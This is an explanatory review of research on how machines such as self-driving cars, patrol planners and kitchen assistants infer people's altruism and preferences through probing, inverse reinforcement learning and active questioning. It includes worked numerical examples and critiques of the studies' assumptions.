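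Clarity also determines how much room the car leaves. The paper measures danger by *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which here is the average distance by which the car avoids a collision in the worst 5% of cases. For a normal distribution, this average is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. If the expected clearance is 5 metres, the average over the worst 5% is 2.9 metres when the standard deviation is 1 metre, and 0.9 metres when it is 2 metres.

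The car should keep this figure above a fixed minimum plus a buffer proportional to the variance of θ. As clarity rises, the buffer shrinks, and the car may also use up its remaining margin faster from one step to the next. The limit is soft, so a plan can break it but incurs a penalty. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) describes an earlier controller from the same group. That controller rewarded probing by the expected fall in entropy and kept the limit on tail risk fixed, regardless of how much the car knew.

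### What probing may cost

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the car may do on its other objectives to gain information. Compared with the plan that would be best without the penalty for low clarity, the car will choose a plan that does worse on those objectives only if that plan reduces the penalty by at least as much. The penalty can't exceed its weight times (1 − present clarity), because the model assumes that clarity doesn't fall. With a weight of 10, the penalty can therefore worsen the car's total on its other objectives by at most 5 when clarity is 0.5, and at most 1 when it is 0.9, apart from any error by the program that searches for the best plan.

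This limit applies to each plan separately, and the car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. It covers only the car's own costs, so it doesn't include the effect on a driver who has to brake for a probe. It also leaves out any probing the car does to raise its clarity about the driver so that it can drive with a smaller margin, because that probing is counted in the proof as part of the ordinary plan.

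A second result compares the car with one that knows θ from the start. If the remaining ambiguity and the planning errors both vanish over time, the average gap between the two cars falls to zero. The proof assumes that θ is fixed, that the car's estimate is as accurate as its variance implies, and that a small error about θ changes a plan's value only slightly. If small errors never matter much, low uncertainty means there is little left worth knowing. Otherwise the car may stop learning too early or too late.

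### Low uncertainty is not the same as enough information

A simplified version of the clarity rule does well in Geary and colleagues' lane change, where every altruism coefficient α from 0 to 1 is equally likely. (Neither paper makes this comparison.) The initial variance is 1/12, which gives a clarity of 0.923. A nudge raises clarity to 0.980, whichever way the driver responds. The reward for nudging is 0.5 lower than for merging behind, so the car will nudge if the weight on clarity is above about 9. If the driver ignores the nudge, trying to merge ahead would raise clarity by another 0.015 on average but reduce the reward by 5.22, so the car would try it only if the weight were nearly 350 or more. For any weight between these two, the car nudges once and then acts on the driver's response, which is also the best choice according to value of information.

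The rule fails when a small difference in α matters a lot. Suppose the car has narrowed α to between 0.25 and 0.31. Clarity is now 0.9997, so the reward for probing and the extra safety buffer are both almost zero. But drivers make room for a merging car only if their α is above 0.278, and the probability that this driver's is remains only 54%. Knowing for certain whether the driver would make room would raise the car's expected payoff from 1 to 2.07, a slightly bigger improvement than the first nudge brought. Wang and colleagues' assumption about small errors excludes this case, because in Geary and colleagues' game a tiny difference in α can decide whether the car gets 3 or −10.

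The rule can also lead a machine to ask questions whose answers won't affect its decision. If storing the surplus food is better for both types of owner, learning the owner's type would still raise clarity from 0.94 to 1, so a machine that gives clarity enough weight would ask.

Clarity also depends on the scale. In the lane change, the car starts with a clarity of 0.92, as if it had little left to learn. On the λ scale, which has no upper limit, the same belief has no finite variance, so its clarity is 0. A designer can adjust the weights to suit the scale, but "the car is 92% clear about this driver" means nothing unless the scale is given.

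### Five controllers in 5,000 simulations

Wang and colleagues compared their controller with four others in lane merges and at intersections without traffic lights. They ran each controller 500 times in each setting, for a total of 5,000 runs. RA-MPPI manages tail risk but has no model of the driver's character. AIG-MPC follows Sadigh and colleagues' work on information gathering and uses fixed safety limits. D-MPPI and ID-SMPC both account for what the car may learn from a move.

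| Controller | Merge: success | Merge: collisions | Intersection: success | Intersection: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity-based | 94.6% | 1.2% | 93.2% | 1.4% |
| D-MPPI | 92.6% | 1.4% | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| ID-SMPC | 91.4% | 1.6% | 90.4% | 1.6% |
| AIG-MPC | 86.6% | 3.0% | 84.4% | 3.2% |
| RA-MPPI | 85.6% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 3.8% |

The clarity-based controller did best on both measures in both settings, but its lead over D-MPPI is small. The two controllers are one collision apart in each setting, since a rate of 1.2% means 6 collisions in 500 runs and 1.4% means 7. The 2-point difference in successful merges could also be chance. D-MPPI merged faster, in 5.5 seconds instead of 6.0. Wang and colleagues ran it with its published settings, whereas they tuned the other three comparison controllers for these tests.

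The lead over AIG-MPC and RA-MPPI is too large to be chance, though it may be weak evidence about probing. AIG-MPC is meant to probe, but the version in this comparison evidently didn't learn much about the driver. Its clarity in the merges averaged 0.62, with almost no variation between runs, while RA-MPPI, which doesn't try to learn about the driver, averaged 0.65.

In a second set of 2,880 simulations, Wang and colleagues removed parts of their own controller.

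| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |
| Probing without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Fixed margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Best guess only, ignoring uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |

Adding the adaptive margin to a car that probes reduced collisions by more than half, but the version with a fixed margin had the fewest collisions. Compared with that version, the full controller, which both probes and adapts its margin, finished more than two seconds sooner and succeeded more often. It also had nearly twice the collision rate. Wang and colleagues call this a favourable balance, but whether it is depends on how much delay is acceptable to avoid a collision. They didn't test an adaptive margin without probing, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from relaxing the margin and how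 much from learning about the driver.

Each of these simulated drivers kept a fixed θ throughout, but Schwarting and colleagues' estimates for real drivers changed within a few seconds. If a car assumes θ is fixed, its estimate becomes more certain with every observation, so it gives each new one less weight. If a cooperative driver then becomes less cooperative, the car will be slow to notice, and by then it will have given up its extra buffer. Wang and colleagues leave the case of drivers who change during the interaction to future work.

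### When only one move reveals anything

The clarity-based car can learn something from almost any move that affects the other driver. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider leaders who may learn nothing at all unless they choose the right move. As in Geary and colleagues' lane change, the leader commits to a move and the follower replies. The follower doesn't always choose the best reply, but chooses better replies more often. The probability of each reply is proportional to

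exp(η × the follower's expected reward)

where η measures how sharply the follower responds to rewards. At η = 0 the replies are random, and at very high values the follower almost always picks the best one.

In one of their test games, only the leader's move 1 is informative. The follower can reply yes or no. If the leader plays move 1, the follower gets ω for yes and 0 for no. After any other move, the follower gets 0 either way and replies at random. The leader gets 1 if the follower says yes to move 1, 0 if the follower says no to it, and 0.75 for playing any other move. The true ω is 1 and η is 2, so the follower says yes to move 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

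Move 1 is therefore worth 0.88 to the leader, compared with 0.75 for the others. But the leader doesn't know ω, and move 1 is worth more than 0.75 only if ω is above about 0.55 (half the natural logarithm of 3). A leader who believes ω is lower than this, and who always plays the move that looks best, will never try move 1. No other move can correct that belief, so the leader loses 0.13 in every round.

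Looking one step ahead does not always help either. Suppose the leader thinks that ω is equally likely to be 0 or 1. (These numbers and the calculations from them are not in the paper.) Move 1 is then worth 0.69 on average, 0.06 less than the 0.75 the leader could get otherwise. If the follower says yes, the probability that ω is 1 rises to 64% and the worth of move 1 to 0.743, still below 0.75. A single answer can't change what the leader does next, so its value of information is zero. But two yeses in a row raise the probability to 76% and the worth of move 1 to 0.79. A leader who tries move 1, tries it again after a yes, and keeps playing it after a second yes will come out ahead if at least four more rounds follow. Rules that value one test at a time, including the repaired version of Geary and colleagues' bonus, don't count this gain.

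### Choosing the most informative move

Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, like the altruism formula, where α sets the weights. The leader has to learn these weights. They prove that in some games a leader who always plays the same policy cannot learn enough to play well, even from infinitely many replies.

Their algorithm begins with a warm-up in which the leader plays a mixture of moves chosen in advance so that the replies depend on all the weights that can be learned. The leader then estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the observed replies most probable. In each later round, the leader scores every possible policy by how strongly the replies to it would depend on the weights, a quantity called *Fisher information*. Dependence on weights that are still uncertain raises the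 score more. The leader plays the policy with the highest score, observes the reply and estimates the weights again. After a set number of rounds, K, the leader adopts the policy that would be best if the final estimate were correct.

The guarantee limits how much worse this policy is than the one a leader who knew the true weights would choose. With high probability, this loss is at most proportional to d/√K, where d is the number of weights and K is the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic terms and factors that depend on the game. Halving this limit takes about four times as many rounds. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√K rate in the hardest games.

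The guarantee requires a warm-up that grows exponentially with η and with the size of the weights. For the main experiment, the formula gives about 100,000 rounds before constants and logarithmic terms, but the experiment used 50 or none. Its results therefore have to be judged without the guarantee.

Bergerault and colleagues simulated anti-poaching patrols in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using recorded elephant movements. The rangers choose among 23 patrol routes, and the poachers among 23 places to hunt. Three weights describe how the poachers respond to the value of a place, to the patrols there, and to the two together. With up to 1,600 observed poacher actions, over 50 repetitions, the active method did better than choosing patrols at random. It also roughly matched or beat methods that learned from rangers who already played an expert strategy. Its advantage over these was clearest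 when the rangers were given new priorities and had to plan with the weights already learned. In the game with one informative move, the active method learned ω quickly, while random choice did worse as the number of uninformative moves increased.

The method is good for new priorities because it ignores the leader's own payoffs when choosing tests. For the same reason, it is a poor rule for when to stop. In the game with one informative move, the leader will play move 1 in all K rounds, because no other move reveals anything. This is harmless when ω is 1, since move 1 is also the best move. If ω were 0, the leader would get 0.5 a round instead of 0.75, and would keep taking that loss long after the answer was clear. The score identifies the test from which the leader will learn most, but somebody else has to decide how many tests are worth running.

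The leader also has to know η, because the replies depend only on the product of η and ω. If a follower says yes to move 1 only 60% of the time, ω may be small or the follower may be careless. In the lane change, a driver who sometimes ignores a nudge may be less generous than others or may not be paying attention.

### Evidence that drivers test each other

If human drivers already probe each other, a nudge from a self-driving car would be less intrusive. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, looked for signs of such probing in 42 lane changes from recordings of highway traffic. They modelled the driver changing lanes as having four motives: self-interest, consideration for the other driver, making their own intentions clear ("pride"), and finding out about the other driver ("inquiry"). They measured inquiry by how much the other driver's response is expected to reveal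 about how close that driver is willing to follow. They looked for the weights on these motives that best reproduced what each driver did.

In one case, a driver travelling at about 22 metres per second slowed down before moving in front of another car. A model without the communication motives predicted that the driver would stay in lane and speed up. Adding those motives led the model to predict the slowing, because slowing down would make the other driver's response show more clearly whether they meant to make room or block the way. This reduced the error in the predicted position three seconds later by up to 6 metres. But the driver may have slowed down just to line up with a gap.

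For lane changes that drivers had to make, such as those at a merge, the full model's predictions on test scenes were off by 1.46 metres on average, compared with 1.57 metres without inquiry. For optional lane changes, the errors were 1.07 and 1.12 metres. Inquiry thus reduced the average error by 5 to 11 centimetres. The test is also easier than it looks, because Li and colleagues cut each interaction of about 15 seconds into 50 three-second scenes, then used 35 to fit the model and 15 to test it. These scenes must overlap, so the model was fitted to parts of what it was later tested on.

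The average weight on inquiry was close to zero in both kinds of lane change (−0.006 and −0.026), but it varied widely between drivers. This would fit with some drivers making an effort to test others and about as many avoiding it. Li and colleagues also asked ten people in driving simulators how clearly each had expressed their intentions and understood the other driver, but this did not measure probing. The evidence that drivers probe each other is therefore weak, and it does not show whether they would accept being probed by a machine.

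### People who know they are being tested

Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower replies to each move on its merits, without considering what the leader will learn from the reply. Geary and colleagues assume the same about drivers. A person who knows that the machine is testing them and will act on the result may respond differently.

Geary and colleagues' payoffs can be used to work out when a driver would gain by pretending to be tougher than they are, though the calculations here are not theirs. Suppose the car nudges in the first of two rounds. If the driver gives way, the car merges ahead of them in the second round, and otherwise it merges behind. A driver with an α of 0.6 who responds honestly gives way both times, for a total payoff of 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2, including their concern for the car. If they ignore the nudge instead, they get 0.6 in the first round and 1.8 in the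 second, when the car merges behind them, for a total of 2.4. Every driver with an α between 0.5 and about 0.62 does better by pretending to be tougher.

If drivers plan ahead, only 38% give way to the nudge instead of half, and the car's average over the two rounds falls from 2.5 to 1.92. Merging behind twice would earn 2, so the car should not nudge. With three rounds the nudge is worthwhile again, but the car gains only 0.45 from it instead of 1.5. A car that knows about the pretence can correct its estimate of α, but drivers will still give way less often.

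Real drivers may also exploit self-driving cars' caution and bully them, as Li and colleagues mention. A car that takes this behaviour as evidence of a driver's general character will underestimate how considerate that driver is towards people.

Selfish drivers gain nothing by feigning altruism in this game, because the car cuts in front of drivers who seem generous. Feigning altruism can benefit selfish people when the machine rewards those who seem generous. Suppose the courier firm from the surplus food example offered a free weekly delivery, worth 1, to owners who donated food in their first week. A selfish owner loses 4 by donating instead of storing, and would recover this after four deliveries. If the firm required a donation every week, a selfish owner would lose 4 each week for a delivery worth 1, and would stop donating.

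Continued testing thus makes selfish people give up more to keep pretending, while a rule that stops testing once the machine is confident limits how long they have to pretend. A patient poacher could stay away from the best hunting ground while the rangers are learning, then go there once they have settled on their patrols. On the road, a driver could make room until the car was confident they were altruistic and then close the gap, and a car using Wang and colleagues' controller would by then have reduced its safety margin. But checking more often would also mean retesting all the honest drivers.

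## Telling concern for others apart from private taste

In the driving tests, researchers specify what the other driver gains and loses from each outcome, so the main unknown is how much that driver cares about others. A machine that works with real people seldom has this information. Suppose a cook in a shared kitchen passes her partner an onion. She may care whether her partner can finish the soup, or she may just enjoy passing onions. The machine doesn't need to know which is true to predict whether she will pass the next onion to the same partner, but it does need to know if it has to predict how she will treat somebody else or act on her behalf.

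### One onion and many explanations

Let r be what the cook herself gets out of passing the onion (her intrinsic reward), b what her partner gains from it, and λ her altruism level. The strength of her preference for passing the onion over keeping it is

r + λb

A machine can estimate this strength from how often she passes the onion. If she follows the exponential rule that Bergerault and colleagues use for followers, with η set to 1, she passes it 50% of the time at a strength of 0, 73% at a strength of 1, and 98% at a strength of 4.

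Suppose the partner gains 2 and the machine observes a strength of 4. Then r + 2λ = 4, and many pairs of r and λ fit. These pairs lead to very different predictions about other partners.

| r | λ | Strength if partner gains 2 | Strength if partner gains 0 | Strength if partner loses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
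| −2 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −8 |

Watching the cook pass more onions to the same partner would measure the 4 more precisely, but it wouldn't rule out any of the rows. That requires watching the cook with a partner who gains nothing, perhaps because he already has enough onions. If the strength with that partner is 1, then r is 1 and λ is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

In general, λ is the difference in strength divided by the difference in what the partners gain. Two partners who gain the same amount are therefore no better than one, and if they gain nearly the same amount, small errors in the strengths become large errors in λ. Even in this example, a small chance variation changes the estimate noticeably. A strength of 4 predicts that the cook will pass about 98 onions out of 100, but if she happens to pass 96, the estimated strength falls to 3.2 and λ to 1.1.

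The difference between r and λ also matters for a machine that adds up everybody's intrinsic rewards, as one version of the surplus food assistant did. If r is 1, passing the onion adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the total. If r is −2, passing it adds nothing, because the cook's loss cancels her partner's gain, even though she is just as keen to pass it.

### What a second partner can reveal

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a more general version of this result. They study games that last many steps, and use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would produce the observed behaviour. At each step the game is in some state, such as where the cooks are standing and what they are carrying. Everybody acts, and their actions determine how likely each possible next state is.

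As before, each player adds λ times the others' average intrinsic reward to their own. A player's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and that player's own action, so any pleasure the cook takes in passing an onion counts as private taste, and her partner's soup matters to her only through λ. The players follow a long-run version of the exponential rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected value from then on). When all the players respond to one another this way, the result is a *quantal response equilibrium*.

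Even if an observer knows λ, watching the cook with one partner isn't enough to determine her tastes. Suppose she enjoys putting an onion on the counter but dislikes seeing one lie there. If her partner always takes the onion at the next step, the pleasure and displeasure can cancel out, and she will behave like a cook with neither taste. A slow partner leaves the onion there longer, so she will put out fewer.

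According to the theorem, if each person plays in two groups that are different enough, the observer can work out everybody's λ exactly, and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant. Not knowing λ in advance doesn't make the requirement any stricter. This need not take many groups. If three cooks work in pairs, three pairs are enough for each cook to have two partners.

Whether two partners are "different enough" depends on the rank of a matrix, which is its number of independent columns. For each action the cook can take, Villin and Dimitrakakis make a table, T, of the probability of moving from each state to every other while a given partner plays as usual. They then calculate I − γT, where I is the identity matrix and γ discounts later rewards. They stack the results for all the cook's actions and put the two partners' stacks side by side. The combined matrix must have a rank of 2S − 1,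 where S is the number of states. With two states, it has four columns and needs a rank of 3. If both partners behave the same way, the two halves are identical and the rank is at most 2.

The rank condition is demanding. Suppose the cook likes picking up an onion as much as she dislikes letting go of it. Whether she picks one up usually depends on her alone, so these tastes cancel out whoever she works with. The condition then fails, and no choice of partners will reveal these tastes. This particular gap is harmless, because tastes that always cancel out never affect what she does.

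The condition is also not quite sufficient. Suppose one partner loves stirring, another loves chopping, and nothing the cook does affects how much stirring or chopping they get to do. They change the kitchen in different ways, so the rank condition can hold. But the cook can neither help nor hinder them, so her concern for them never affects her behaviour, and her λ can't be inferred from it. Villin and Dimitrakakis's proof assumes that the partners' expected rewards vary from state to state, which the rank condition doesn't guarantee.

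### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the observer knows exactly how each group behaves, which would take unlimited data. It also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's intrinsic rewards, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable for people who know each other well. If the cook is wrong about her partner's rewards, she can look more altruistic than she is. Suppose her r is 1 and her λ is 0.75, and she thinks her partner gains 4 from the onion when the real gain is 2. Her strength is then 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4, and the machine will estimate her λ at 1.5, twice its real value.

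All the players also share the same β, so they are equally consistent in their choices. In a real kitchen, a partner who chooses less consistently than the cook may seem to want the onion less than he really does, which again makes the cook look more altruistic.

The assumption most likely to fail is that a person has the same λ towards everybody. Suppose the cook's r is 1, and her λ is 1.5 towards a friend who gains 2 but 0 towards a colleague who gains 1. The machine observes strengths of 4 and 1. If it assumes a single λ, it calculates a λ of 3 and an r of −2. It then concludes that she dislikes passing onions but cares a great deal about both people, when she actually likes passing them and cares only about the friend's gain. A third partner who gains nothing would expose the mistake, because the machine would predict a strength of −2 and observe 1.

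### Results in random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four simulated agents, with altruism levels ranging from −5 to 5, made four possible groups of three. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided equally among the four groups.

The main method first estimates how each group behaves. It then searches for intrinsic rewards and altruism levels under which each agent's behaviour would be close to an exponential response to the others. Closer matches count as more plausible explanations. A more direct method calculates the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks how well it predicts the recordings. The table gives the mean squared error in λ, scaled so that 1 is the error expected from guessing. MAMQL and MAAIRL are earlier methods that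 can learn from only one group.

| Method | One group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Direct method | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| MAMQL | 0.855 | not applicable |
| MAAIRL | 3.313 | not applicable |

If guessing means picking a random number between −5 and 5, an error of 0.352 corresponds to being off by about 2.4, and 0.024 to being off by about 0.6. That is a large improvement, but 0.6 is still more than half the distance between indifference (λ = 0) and equal concern (λ = 1).

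The direct method did well even with one group. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about what behaviour alone can settle, and the program also starts with assumptions about which rewards are likely. When Villin and Dimitrakakis weakened those assumptions almost to nothing, the estimates of intrinsic rewards became no better than guesses. With four groups, the direct method took about 100 minutes, compared with just over six for the main method. It was also less reliable in games with four players.

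For the four-player games, the researchers used six agents, who can form 15 different groups of four. Using as few as five of these groups greatly reduced the error. Using more involved a trade-off, because the total number of recordings was fixed and each group therefore contributed fewer.

Both methods worked poorly when the agents chose almost at random, and also when they almost always chose the best action. If a cook passes every onion, for example, an observer can tell that her preference is strong but not how strong it is.

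### Kindness based on a wrong estimate

The other experiment used a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work each shift. One gets a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All three are indifferent to their partners or slightly spiteful, with a λ between −0.25 and 0. They can hinder each other by blocking the pot. The methods received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs.

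Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with a machine that pursued that chef's estimated tastes plus λ times the estimated tastes of the remaining chef. They could set λ anywhere from −8 to 8. They compared how well the remaining chef did with this machine and with one given everyone's real tastes. Averaged over the settings of λ, the error was 0.025 when the estimates came from three pairs and 0.330 when they came from one. The main method could thus produce a helpful partner from observations of only indifferent or spiteful chefs.

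With estimates from MAMQL the error was 0.450, and when the researchers turned up the machine's λ, the remaining chef did no better and sometimes did worse. An example with different numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a chef with a λ of −0.25 stands in front of the pot, which wastes his own time (r = −1) and lowers his partner's reward by 8. The strength of his preference for standing there is −1 + (−0.25) × (−8) = 1, so he often does it. A machine that takes this for private taste will conclude that he likes standing at the pot. If it replaces his partner and tries to be kind, it will keep the pot free for him to stand at, even if that means less soup, and a higher λ will give this mistake more weight.

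The machine's success depended more on learning what the chefs liked than on measuring their spite. With three pairs, the error in λ was 0.008. If "guessing" means the same as before, the estimates were off by about 0.26, as wide as the whole range of the chefs' altruism levels. This did no harm because the researchers chose the machine's λ. A machine that had to predict which chefs would block each other would need better estimates.

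### Choosing whom to put together

The algorithm uses whatever groups it is given, and Villin and Dimitrakakis leave actively selecting informative groups to future work. An active version would have to decide who works with whom, on what task and for how long.

In the onion example, once the machine has established that the strength is 4 with a partner who gains 2, a partner who gains nothing is a good choice for the next test. A cook with a λ of 1 would pass him 88% of the onions, and one with a λ of 1.5 would pass him 73%. A partner who gains 10 differs more from the first partner but is much less useful, because both cooks would pass him practically every onion. The machine therefore needs a partner for whom the remaining explanations predict visibly different behaviour. It also needs a rough estimate of what each partner gains, and may have to spend the first few shifts getting one before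 it can choose a good test.

The machine can stop testing once every remaining explanation leads to the same shift rota. Until then, its tests burden the people in them, even if only later colleagues benefit. Somebody who already has enough onions gains nothing from being given more, and a spiteful chef's new partner may spend the shift unable to reach the pot.

A machine could also keep the same partner and vary the choice. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, asked 83 people to predict the choices of four computer players, labeled utilitarian, selfish, competitive and masochistic. The first three all accepted an offer of 4 extra points for themselves and 2 for somebody else, so that offer didn't distinguish them. But two of the other offers are enough to identify all four players.

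| Computer player | Gain 2, other gains 4 | Lose 2, other gains 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Accepts | Accepts |
| Selfish | Accepts | Refuses |
| Competitive | Refuses | Refuses |
| Masochistic | Refuses | Accepts |

Real people are less consistent than these players, and they don't come in four types. The participants didn't seem to think in types either. A model that places each player's motives on a continuous scale explained the participants' predictions better than any of more than 15,000 models that allowed only a few types.

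### Sharing onions online

In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) studied whether people would pass onions to another chef in an online cooking game. The 300 participants were adults living in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each made soup in a kitchen next to a computer-controlled chef who had to walk much further for onions. Participants could put an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens for the other chef, but this took time, and they had only 60 seconds to score as many points as possible.

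In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The gap was less than half the spread within either group, and it was statistically significant only in that round. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, so knowing which group a person belongs to does little to predict how much they will share.

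Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function for each group. The function for Latino participants assigned higher values to an onion being on the bridge and to the other chef holding one. By the researchers' measure, the machine trained on Latino participants assigned more value to sharing than the one trained on White participants. Both fell between machines trained on players who always shared and machines trained on players who never did.

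These reward functions reproduce the groups' behaviour but don't show why people behaved that way. Every participant was helping the same sort of chef with the same long walk, so the value of an onion on the bridge combines r and λb, as it does with a single partner in the onion example. The computer also called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed, so some participants may just have been responding to a request. The researchers could have separated concern from taste by giving some participants a neighbour who had plenty of onions. They did apply the learned rewards to six new kitchen layouts, but the participants had played in only one.

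The study also shows how quickly sharing can change. In the second round, participants moved to the side with the long walk. Half of them had a neighbour who gave them onions, and half had one who never did. When they moved back for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as before. The others shared about as many as before, although they too had found out how long the walk was. Receiving help therefore seems to have made the difference, though it may have made people more generous or just reminded them what the bridge was for. In either case, a machine that measured altruism in the first round and assumed it was fixed would have greatly underestimated how much the participants who received help would share in the third.

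### What people want and what others expect

Stanley and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 73 students, in groups of four to eight, took turns choosing between two ways of allocating points to themselves and another player, and predicting what other players would choose. Each payoff was a random number from 1 to 5, and players had eight seconds to respond. By varying all four payoffs, the researchers could separate concern for the other player from a dislike of unequal outcomes. These motives are hard to tell apart when people divide a fixed sum, because giving more to somebody who has less also narrows the gap.

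The researchers estimated the weights behind people's own choices, and the weights that people initially assumed other players had.

| Motive | Average weight in people's own choices | Average weight they assumed in others |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other player's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |

People thus underestimated how self-interested others were. They also expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, when the opposite was true. Their assumptions about others' concern had almost no correlation with their own concern (0.03), so a machine can't infer how generous somebody is from how generous they think other people are. It also shouldn't take its starting belief from these assumptions, because they give a λ (the weight on the other player's payoff divided by the weight on one's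 own) of about 0.33, while people's choices give only 0.07.

About a third of the students put a negative weight on the other player's payoff. Stanley and colleagues interpret this as a sign that spite is more common than earlier studies suggested. However, the students were playing for points and received course credit, not money, so they lost no money by being spiteful. They might also meet the same player again, so some may have been punishing a rival, and others may have been generous in the hope of getting something back.

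Among people with positive weights, the researchers report that self-interest outweighs concern for others by about nine to one. This figure comes from only 30 people and depends heavily on the method of averaging. The researchers averaged the individual ratios, so a few people with very little concern for others can raise the result a great deal. If one person's ratio is 1.5 to 1 and another's is 49 to 1, the average is about 25 to 1, which describes neither of them. Averaging the share of weight that each person puts on their own payoff instead gives 75.5%, or about three to one. A machine would start with an α of 0.10 if it used the first figure and 0.25 if it used the second.

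### Is one number per person enough?

Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for how people value outcomes, using a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. The altruism coefficient α did badly. A formula with weights of 1 − α and α, and an exponent that lets the felt value of a payoff grow faster or slower than its size, came 255th, 1,847 points behind the best. A formula with λ and a similar exponent had the same number of parameters but was only 769 points behind. One likely reason α did worse is that it can't describe spite.

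The best-scoring formula has seven parameters, but its lead is not as convincing as it looks. The researchers fitted a separate set of parameters to each of the 73 people, while the score penalised only one set. If it penalised every set, the reported results would favour a formula with no more than four parameters per person, though the researchers did not do this recalculation. Some of the seven parameters are also hard to estimate because each person made so few choices. In tests on simulated people, the estimated weights on one's own and the other player's payoffs correlated with the true values at 0.83 and 0.86, but the correlations for the exponents were between 0.37 and 0.67.

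Simpler formulas still suggest that concern for others depends on who is ahead. The best three-parameter formula has separate weights for disliking being ahead and disliking being behind, and none for general altruism. Ignoring the exponents, a person with the average weights in the table behaves as if λ were about 0.7 when they are ahead and about 0.05 when they are behind. A machine that watched such a person only while they were ahead would greatly overestimate their generosity when they were behind. In the online kitchen, participants were always on the better-supplied side when they had the chance to share.

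Tests of social value orientation give stable scores, but they repeat the same choices about an anonymous stranger. The online kitchen and the students' choices suggest that concern for others also depends on whether somebody has just helped and on who is better off. Villin and Dimitrakakis recognise this limitation and suggest letting altruism depend on the state of the game and on what has happened so far.

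A more realistic description needs more tests. Suppose the cook has one λ when she is ahead of her partner and another when she is behind. The machine now has three unknowns, including r, so it needs three different situations. If the strength is 4 when she is ahead and her partner gains 2, and 1 when her partner gains nothing, her λ when ahead is still 1.5. The machine can find the other λ by watching her with a partner who is doing better than she is and still needs an onion. If the strength there is 1.1, her λ when behind is only 0.05. A third λ for partners who have recently helped her would require a fourth situation, in which her partner has already helped her.

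## Asking people directly about moral choices

When a person's behaviour mixes concern for others with private taste, a machine can instead describe a choice and ask them to make it. Researchers often use choices in which the person answering has no stake. In one much-studied example, two patients need a kidney transplant, only one kidney is available, and the person decides who should get it. These choices test how the person weighs other people's claims against each other, not how much they care about others compared with themselves.

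Learning somebody's views this way can take a lot of questions. Active learning aims to reduce the number by choosing each question based on the earlier answers. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulated people to test whether this works for moral judgments.

### Picking the next question

The system describes each patient by features, such as the years of life they would gain and their number of dependents. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features to get a score, and predicts that the person will choose the patient with the higher score. After every answer, it adjusts the weights to fit all the answers so far.

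Keswani and colleagues tested two ways of picking the next pair. The *boundary method* picks the pair whose scores are closest to a tie. Suppose the current weights are 1 for each year and 4 for each dependent. If the first patient would gain ten more years and the second has one more dependent, the scores differ by 6, and the system predicts that the person will choose the first patient. If the first patient would gain only four more years, the scores are equal and the system can't predict the answer, so it asks about that pair. In the simulations, the program generated 1,000 random pairs each time and picked the one with the smallest gap.

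The *Bayesian method* keeps a probability distribution over the weights and picks the pair with the highest information gain, which it calculates as

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known

If two patients are almost identical, the system can't predict which one the person will choose, and knowing the person's weights wouldn't help, because the person would be guessing too. The information gain from asking is therefore close to zero. The gain is a full bit if half of the plausible weights strongly favor one patient and the other half strongly favor the other.

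### Questions people can answer

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used the same formula to make robots' questions easier to answer. Their example is a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, which starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. *Volume removal*, a popular method at the time, chose the question that would rule out the most possibilities. The robot would therefore ask whether the person preferred 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could tell apart.

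Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with identical options. It had worked in practice only because the search programs tended not to find such questions. Information gain gives them the lowest score. People found the questions chosen by information gain easier, both in simulated tasks and with a real robot. The robot also learned faster in simulation. The researchers also set a cost for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and had the robot stop asking when the next question was no longer worth its cost. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as standard for learning preferences.

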